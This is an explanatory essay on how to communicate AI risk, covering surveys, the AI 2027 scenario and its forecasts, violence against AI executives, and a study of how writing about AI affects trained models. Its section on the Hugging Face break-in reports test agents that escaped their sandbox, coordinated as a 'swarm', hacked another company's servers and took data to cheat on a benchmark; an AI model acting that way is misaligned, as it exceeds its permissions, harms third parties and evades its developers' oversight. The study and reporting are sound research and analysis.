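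*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal attempts to block state AI laws. Seventy percent said AI companies should face major fines if a chatbot convinces a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% said the same if an AI system goes rogue and shuts down a power plant. The rogue AI scenario is much closer to science fiction, but people were about equally willing to punish the company when the damage was specific.

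Toscano and Stone also told each person about a candidate with a randomly chosen party and position on AI. Candidates who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children gained support from both Trump and Harris voters. People only said how they would vote, and Toscano and Stone say to take such statements "with a grain of salt". They didn't test a candidate who warned about extinction.

Leicht has better evidence on credibility. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman to run its public engagement. It parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words. A movement with thousands of speakers would produce many more such remarks, and journalists might well hold the experts responsible for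 them.

But staying out of popular politics also has a disadvantage. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide it. Leading the Future, a network of political groups funded by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Respected experts without voter support are in a weak position against that much money, and Leicht acknowledges that working through insiders has drawbacks.

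The focus groups in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) favoured a story that runs from current harms through real incidents to future catastrophe, so campaigners may not have to choose a single subject. They still have to decide what to demand. Parents who win an age limit on chatbots may see no reason to keep campaigning, so a coalition that asks for audits and liability from the start has some protection against the outcome Leicht fears.

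## Detailed scenarios, real incidents and what people find plausible

Listeners have to believe that a danger could happen before they will accept what campaigners demand. A story is plausible if people can see how one event might lead to the next, and probable if it is likely to come true. Adding detail can make a story more plausible, but it also makes the story less probable, because each new event might not happen.

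Take an invented story about an AI takeover:

1. AI learns to do AI research within a few years.
2. The systems it builds have aims that nobody intended.
3. Their developers don't notice in time.
4. Companies and governments hand those systems a lot of control.
5. The systems use that control to push people aside.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance that all five happen is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the scenario probably won't come true even though each step is likely.

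The bare claim that AI will take over must be at least as likely as this story, because AI takes over in every future where the story comes true. Yet the story can feel more likely because it gives a cause for each event. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one of many possible reasons for a break.

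People can also make the opposite mistake of treating the story's 33% as the chance of any AI takeover. If the story fails at some step, a takeover might still happen another way. If the chance of that is 25%, the total is 33% plus a quarter of the remaining 67%, or about 50%. A critic who shows that one scenario is unlikely may therefore have shown very little about the overall danger.

### Why write a scenario at all?

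In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) called their task impossible and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go. They thought it was still worth trying, just as it is worth it for the US military to game out a war over Taiwan. Writing the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed. It also gave other people dated predictions to check. A claim about next year's revenue is much easier to prove wrong than a claim that AI will be "transformative".

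Eli Lifland and his co-writers wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted a scenario that followed events all the way through, because they knew of no good ones.

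The detail also lets readers find weak assumptions. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts objected that in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, everyone loses their job but nobody is angry, because they all get welfare. The commenter expected mass unemployment to cause so much unrest that voters would demand an end to AI development. A one-line forecast that AI will replace most workers would not have shown that the forecasters expected people to put up with it.

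The best evidence that such stories can be accurate is a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that models would reason in written steps, training runs would cost $100 million and governments would restrict exports of AI chips, but he got many other things wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the scenario as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped to write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge. One good scenario is also only modest evidence, because many people make forecasts and readers remember the ones that worked.

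### The title and the forecasts behind it

*AI 2027* reads more like a thriller than a policy paper, with dated chapters about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. In one of the two endings, developers slow down. In the other, they keep racing, and the AI eventually releases a bioweapon that kills most people and sends drones after the survivors, as the columnist Ethan Zuckerman recounts in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025).

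Yoshua Bengio recommended the story. Vice President J. D. Vance appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview about the AI race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article. The same report quotes Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of AI forecasts, who dismissed the story as fiction.

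The year 2027 was the most likely one in the forecast, though many readers took the title as a prediction. The median, the date by which AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, was later. Suppose, for example, that the chance of AGI arriving is 8% in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but there is a 72% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of it, and the median falls in 2029.

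AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the real medians for strong AGI.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

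When they published it, both men thought AGI probably wouldn't arrive by the date in the title. They said in the text that they were uncertain, but far more people see a title than read a footnote. In November 2025 they added a note near the top to prevent misunderstandings.

The forecasts then moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%, depending on the forecaster.

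### How accurate has it been?

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. The group estimated that progress on the numerical measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule.

| What they predicted | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
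| Best score on a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |

This is a good record for such specific predictions, but some were easy. The first chapter covers the middle of 2025, a few months after publication, and the group admits that one passage it marked as correct was already true in April.

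*Second Thoughts* argued that the overall grade hid the most important miss. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the group had given itself only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that the speedup was growing about as fast as they had expected. That explanation is reasonable, but their original estimate of the starting point was still wrong.

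In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%. They had dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the coding benchmark in the table, so not all of the rise reflects faster progress. They called public salience their biggest error, because the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase. In the scenario, China also consolidated its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hadn't happened.

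After METR's November report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of the scenario, based on AI's share of the speedup. Less than three months earlier, such a large acceleration had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

By contrast, OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, according to Mother Jones. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real work inside OpenAI and Google than on benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the scenario implies. The scenario can therefore look five months ahead or well behind, depending on the company and the measure.

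None of these grades covers the part that made the scenario famous. A commenter on *Second Thoughts* described it as two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of an enormous leap after that. Getting the first right doesn't show that the second will happen. The blog's writer similarly argued that people who expect an explosion in AI ability and people who don't will predict much the same things until AGI is close. Lifland partly disagreed, because he expected useful evidence before then, but he feared that people would ignore it because no single piece would be decisive.

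### Missed dates and overtaken sceptics

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. In a column for Prospect, Zuckerman cites this as a reason to doubt Hinton as a forecaster. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models but employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has withdrawn the prediction, but people still held it against him nine years later, in an article about a different forecast.

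The date in *AI 2027* caused trouble for the scenario before 2027 arrived. In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. Antena 3 ran a headline saying that the end was coming later and AI would no longer destroy the world soon. AI Futures Project complained that some of the articles compared the old most likely year with a new median, and that some attributed to Kokotajlo a projection based on Lifland's assumptions. It conceded that it hadn't displayed the old medians very prominently. Ten months later, Kokotajlo and Lifland were warning about 2027 again.

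People should lose less trust in a forecaster over a missed date than they usually do. Suppose one forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 3%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the miss favours the sceptic by only 97 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1, whereas its arrival would favour the forecaster by 10 to 1. But a listener who remembers only "2027" will think the forecaster was certain, and therefore wrong.

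Sceptics who say only "not for decades" can't be proved wrong for decades. They lose that advantage when they name something AI won't do, as in the joint forecast about independent scientific discovery. Worried forecasters can also underestimate AI progress. One of them, writing for Planned Obsolescence (2026), predicted in January how capable AI would become that year, and by early March her forecast about software tasks looked clearly too low. She publicly checked all ten of her qualitative predictions five months early. Doing so probably helps a forecaster's credibility more than waiting for critics to do it, though nobody measured whether her readers trusted her more.

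In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought many people who revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, without waiting for METR to confirm what the companies were saying. But he cared more about what happens next. He thought plans shouldn't assume that superintelligence will come after 2027, but should have a fallback in case it does. Campaigners could apply the same standard to their messages, since a warning that makes sense only if disaster strikes in 2027 will be useless in 2028, when the danger might be greater.

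### The break-in at Hugging Face

In February 2026, AI Futures Project wrote that AI was very good at helping people hack, but that it was unclear how well AI could hack on its own, a question that was answered in July.

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. The company had switched off some usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

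Agents that were stuck on such tasks got onto the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. They had also found a way to leave messages for one another, and some divided up the work, called themselves a "swarm", and waited when another agent asked them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed any of this. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but weighed that against its goal of finding a solution.

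The agents broke in for a mundane purpose, to cheat on a test. Many already had the right answers, but they had read online that the grading also checked how an agent found them. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff linked the attack to OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July and published a full technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published an independent investigation the same day as the report.

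OpenAI said in its July announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. That is true, but it makes the company look better than the later timeline does, which shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had also seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in early July didn't know about the message board. They fixed the immediate fault, and the tests resumed.

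Hugging Face had trouble defending itself for a different reason. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that safeguards on the leading American model it first tried to use got in the way of its investigation. It then switched to an open model from China's Z.ai.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It shows that agents can escape a test, cooperate without permission and attack another company without their developer noticing, but it isn't evidence that these agents wanted power over people or could have kept it. Some did abandon their own tasks to collect access and login details that might be useful to the group, which is closer to what scenario writers worry about. But the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, and Hugging Face's staff and software stopped them.

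A reporter for Fortune (2026) took the 23-page incident report on the subway and compared it to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, soon cited the incident as an example in the AI Kill Switch Act, which they introduced on 23 July.

### Did the incident make larger dangers credible?

How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the five-step story depends on how likely they already thought step 3 was. Someone who thought developers would almost certainly notice a problem might have given step 3 only a 10% chance. If they gave each of the other four steps 80%, the whole story had about a 4% chance. If the incident persuades them to raise step 3 to 80%, the story's chance rises to 33%. Someone who already had step 3 at 80% has little reason to change their estimate. One incident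 may not justify such a large revision to step 3, but it can remove a listener's main reason for dismissing the rest of the story.

Something like this seems to have happened in focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran in July and August 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

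In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to take catastrophic risks seriously. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most people hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people no longer saw the future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

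The result is encouraging for campaigners who would rather describe events than cite authorities, especially those who sell AI. But Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or any scores, and it had no control group that heard the old script in August. It also changed other parts of the script, adding an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes might have helped, or the August participants might have been easier to persuade.

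The acknowledgement of science fiction is worth testing separately. After hearing the new script, people brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. These comparisons seem to have given people a familiar way to discuss the danger, although advocates have often feared that such comparisons make people laugh at it.

Making the danger credible may also have changed policy views less than Engagious hoped. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The incident could still affect how much they care, but the focus groups didn't measure that.

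### Making a distant risk feel close

For most dangers, communicators can't cite a real incident like the Hugging Face one. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could help people imagine living through such a danger. Their system asks about a person's life, writes the start of a story in which an event affects that person, and suggests phrases as they continue it. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that cause a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. The other, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. Neither experiment was about AI risk.

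One group used the system to write about the risk. A second group read an expert's story on the same subject, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the first group scored than each of the others, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Topic | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with writing about something unrelated |
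|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Science funding | +0.36 | +0.80 |
| | Satellite attack | +0.38 | +0.90 |
| Support for policies against it | Science funding | +0.16 | +0.10, not significant |
| | Satellite attack | +0.54 | +0.67 |

The personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they clearly changed policy views only on satellites. In the science experiment, people who already knew the subject well hardly changed their policy views. Superintelligence might resemble satellite attacks, since most people have never thought about it in detail, but it is much harder to include in a story about everyday life, such as someone's commute.

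The comparison with the expert's story isn't entirely fair in the science experiment, because people using the system imagined their own delayed treatment, while the others read about a girl whose cancer was cured. The satellite experiment is better evidence because it compared two stories about disruption.

A campaigner could use this technique to help people take a real danger seriously, but it would also work for an imaginary one. Ashkinaze and colleagues illustrate their software with a scenario in which gravity stops working. A story in which readers float to the ceiling of their own kitchen might feel very close, but it would not be evidence that gravity will fail. Anyone who uses personal stories about AI should separately state how likely the events are.

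### President Trump's change of tone

President Donald Trump also changed how he talked about AI between September and November 2026. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 29 September he signed the White House accord with six companies, and within a week he announced an AI task force. In early November, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but Bloomberg reported that he still opposed any robust regulation.

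None of this coverage establishes why his tone changed. The Hugging Face incident can't be the whole explanation, because he made the "hoax" remark almost two months after OpenAI disclosed it. The call from 22 national leaders, pressure from AI company employees, talk of a meeting with Xi Jinping, and a midterm election campaign all came in between, and any of them could have mattered.

The change may also be smaller than it sounds. Someone can want guardrails against fraud or hacking and still think the risk of extinction is a hoax. Trump didn't withdraw his earlier remark when he spoke in November.

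## Unintended effects of publicising extreme scenarios

People who believe a warning about AI don't always respond as the speaker hoped. Some may decide to build the dangerous technology themselves, so that nobody worse builds it first. Others might attack the people building it. The warning also stays on the internet, where developers collect text to train new models.

### Warnings that attract builders

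Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which examines how true information can cause harm, uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk of drawing attention to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm can't investigate every possible method. If a country constantly talks about defending itself against viruses, its enemies learn that viruses are worth investigating as weapons.

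Warnings about AI may draw people with good intentions into developing it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which warned that a machine far more capable than people could take control of the future, became a bestseller, and Transformer credits it with partly motivating the founding of OpenAI. The timing is consistent with that account. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman praised it in a blog post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May he emailed Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

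Altman's email shows how a warning can backfire. A reader accepts that the technology will be enormously powerful and that somebody will build it, then concludes that they should build it themselves because they consider themselves responsible.

It is harder to say what would have happened without Bostrom's book. Musk later sued Altman over OpenAI's direction, and in April 2026 he told the court that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk testified that Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's, and that Google then had all the money, computers and talent. ABC7 San Francisco's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) adds that he had tried to warn President Obama about AI. Saying that he founded OpenAI for safety helped Musk's case. But Google was a formidable rival,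 and had bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014, months before the book came out.

In 2023 Altman also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. So without the book, Musk and Altman would still have had Google to worry about and other people warning them. OpenAI or something like it would quite possibly still have existed, perhaps a little later.

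That is some comfort to Bostrom but not to others who publicise extreme scenarios, because Altman's remark implies that years of warnings helped start two of the leading companies. Daniel Filan, the podcast host who interviewed Christiano, made a similar point in a survey that Transformer quotes. He said if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think something was going wrong.

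The same warnings also drew people into alignment research, so their net effect could be good or bad. Nobody has settled whether studying existential risk does more good than harm. Bostrom admitted in 2011 that it might do more harm, though he liked to believe that it helps on balance.

According to *Transformer*, the AI safety field worked quietly for years, partly for fear of starting a race. Keeping quiet about extreme scenarios might have deterred a few founders in 2014, but it would achieve little now that leading companies openly say they aim to build superintelligence. Clumsy secrecy can even make an idea more attractive. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

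Wording still matters, especially with governments. An official who hears that AI will let its owner dominate the world has a reason to want it first, unless he also hears that nobody could control it. In this respect MIRI's blunt message is safer than a milder warning about losing a race with China, but only if the official believes both that AI will be powerful and that nobody could control it. Altman evidently believed that superintelligence would be powerful, but was more hopeful than Bostrom about controlling it.

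### Does talk of doom advertise the product?

A company that says its product might end the world also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Critics therefore suspect that executives who warn about extinction are promoting their products, as *Nature*'s editors hinted in 2023.

Altman's blog post is evidence against the crudest version of this charge, since he had no AI company to promote when he wrote it. Many other people who warn about extinction have never had one. But a warning can work as an advertisement even if the speaker is sincere.

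Whether it works probably depends on the audience. The public seems unimpressed. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which AI had a worse net rating among voters than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Investors and ambitious engineers may react differently, because they want to be involved in whatever becomes most powerful. They are also the people an attention hazard would draw in. Even so, the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom.

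When executives warn of extinction, listeners can look at what they ask for. Requesting binding limits on their own companies is a poor way to promote them. Executives who use the warning to explain why their company in particular needs billions of dollars deserve more suspicion, and the same executive may well do both. Silence from executives wouldn't help, because the public would know less about what AI developers believe. Independent testing would help more, because people could then judge the product without relying on the company selling it.

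### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set an exterior gate on fire but hurt nobody. Prosecutors say the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. They say he went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there.

The federal complaint alleges that the suspect travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (HSToday, *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home*, 2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

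There is good evidence that he feared extinction. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) report that court documents describe writings about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Prosecutors say he also carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

The cause of the attack is much less clear. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time and accuses prosecutors of oversimplifying the case. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were also looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout. If the prosecutors and the defence are both right, he might have acted because of his illness and chosen his target because he feared AI.

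Two days after the fire, someone shot at the house, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). Police arrested two people, then released them pending investigation. Transformer says the two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, so we cannot yet link the shooting to fear of AI. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at that point.

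The attack quickly became part of the argument over how to talk about AI. Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman was more sympathetic, linking the attack to "great anxiety" about AI and calling the fear justified, according to Semafor's *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI* (2026).

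Reporters also turned to the protest groups, including PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) "unequivocally" condemned the attack. It said he had posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence, although moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in the group and had never attended its events.

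### Can a warning seem to justify violence?

Most people accept that force is justified against someone who is about to kill a crowd. Someone who believes that building superintelligence will kill everyone could see the head of an AI company as that killer, and an attack as the lesser evil. Transformer suggests that a radicalised young man might reason this way.

The argument for violence fails even for someone certain that superintelligence means extinction, because an attack on one executive doesn't stop anyone from building it. The company appoints a successor, its rivals carry on, and the public becomes more suspicious of everyone who shares the attacker's fear. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* says violence is contrary to the group's aims and, more importantly, morally wrong. These are good replies to someone weighing arguments, but a person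 in a mental health crisis may not be doing that.

How a speaker describes the danger may therefore matter as much as the probability they give it. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description can activate mental processes that dry prose does not. John Sherman's remark about burning down the labs is an obvious example of language to avoid. Yudkowsky's TIME article is a harder case because he wanted governments, not private citizens, to use force, but a frightened reader could easily miss the difference.

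Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction almost never leads to violence. Going by The Argument's poll, more than 40 million registered US voters hold this belief, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone. But a single attacker can kill someone, so a tiny rate isn't completely reassuring.

PauseAI argues that the alternative to peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. The group has an interest in this conclusion, and the Altman case doesn't clearly support it. Moreno-Gama spent two years on the server of an organisation that opposes violence, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. But he never took part in the protests and petitions that are meant to give frightened people something to do.

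Members of an organised group can at least notice signs of trouble in one another. In November 2025, when someone associated with another protest group, Stop AI, went missing, the group warned the security teams of major AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others, though it knew of no specific threat. A person who gets all his ideas alone from blog posts has no colleagues to give such a warning.

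Much of the public approval of the attack had little to do with extinction. According to Transformer, people who worked on AI safety quickly condemned it, while strangers on Reddit and Instagram made jokes and asked about a bail fund. Many people had responded similarly to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. People can evidently be angry at rich executives without believing a theory about superintelligence, so toning down the warnings wouldn't remove that anger.

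Transformer also points to the climate movement, which turned a worry among scientists into a global cause without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This suggests that campaigners can warn millions of people about a catastrophe without producing much violence. But Transformer gives no figures, and the comparison with AI is imperfect. Climate change does its damage over decades, while some people warn that AI leaves humanity only a few years. Fossil fuels are so widespread that hardly anyone could imagine stopping climate change by attacking one person, but a few well-known people run the leading AI companies. Climate campaigners also seldom say that everyone will die. And the wider environmental movement did have a violent fringe, including the Earth Liberation Front, which set fire to a Colorado ski resort in 1998.

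To reduce the risk of violence, campaigners would do better to change their wording than to stay silent, because the heads of the AI companies have warned of extinction themselves and the idea would persist anyway. Campaigners can say what they believe about the danger and make clear, whenever it could be in doubt, that attacking people is wrong and wouldn't stop AI. They can also give frightened listeners something lawful to do, which research on fear appeals suggests would make the warning more effective too. Security for executives and psychiatric care also matter, and neither depends on how people talk about AI.

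### Warnings as training data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes AI safety research, news stories and science fiction about machines that turn against people. If most of the text about AI systems portrays them as deceitful, a model might predict that an AI assistant would be deceitful, and behave that way when someone tells it that it is one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

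In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by comparing four versions of a language model. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. The first version was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI and stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% more, made up of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI did something harmful in one set of documents and did the right thing in the other, often after considering the harmful option.

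The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one good and one bad option. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any further training.

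| Training text | Situations the synthetic documents covered | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Existing writing about AI does seem to have made the model worse, since the model chose the bad option less often when that writing was filtered out. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as warnings, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from warnings. Adding documents about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on situations those documents didn't cover, while adding documents about good AI had a far larger effect.

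After pretraining, developers train a model further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers before releasing it. Tice and colleagues did this too, and the benefit of the good examples from pretraining persisted. When they also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version with good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text.

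In the main experiment, the harm from the bad examples did not last. After the further training, the model that had seen extra documents about bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make the behaviour easier to correct in later training. The harm did last when they added the bad examples only towards the end of pretraining. The main experiment is probably the closer match for public warnings, because these are scattered through ordinary web text, whereas developers choose what a model trains on last.

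These results may not apply to the leading models, which are much larger and go through much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning that Tice and colleagues didn't try. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting for hours with access to a computer. Each version was too expensive to train more than once, so luck could partly explain the rise from 45% to 51%, though it is a much less plausible explanation for the fall to 9%.

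The remedy is mostly up to developers and looks fairly mundane. They can add good examples to the training text. Adding them only in the last 1% of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with a difference of about two percentage points after the further training. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by two to four points, which might concern a company in close competition with others.

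Staying silent about AI would add little, since Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI and adding the good examples worked about as well as adding the good examples alone. The good examples often describe a dangerous choice, because a model can't learn from an AI that resists a temptation unless the text describes the temptation.

Detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help a model work out when someone is watching it, so developers may need to filter them out of training data. Technical papers on catching deceptive models often include these details, while a campaigner's warning that AI could kill everyone does not.
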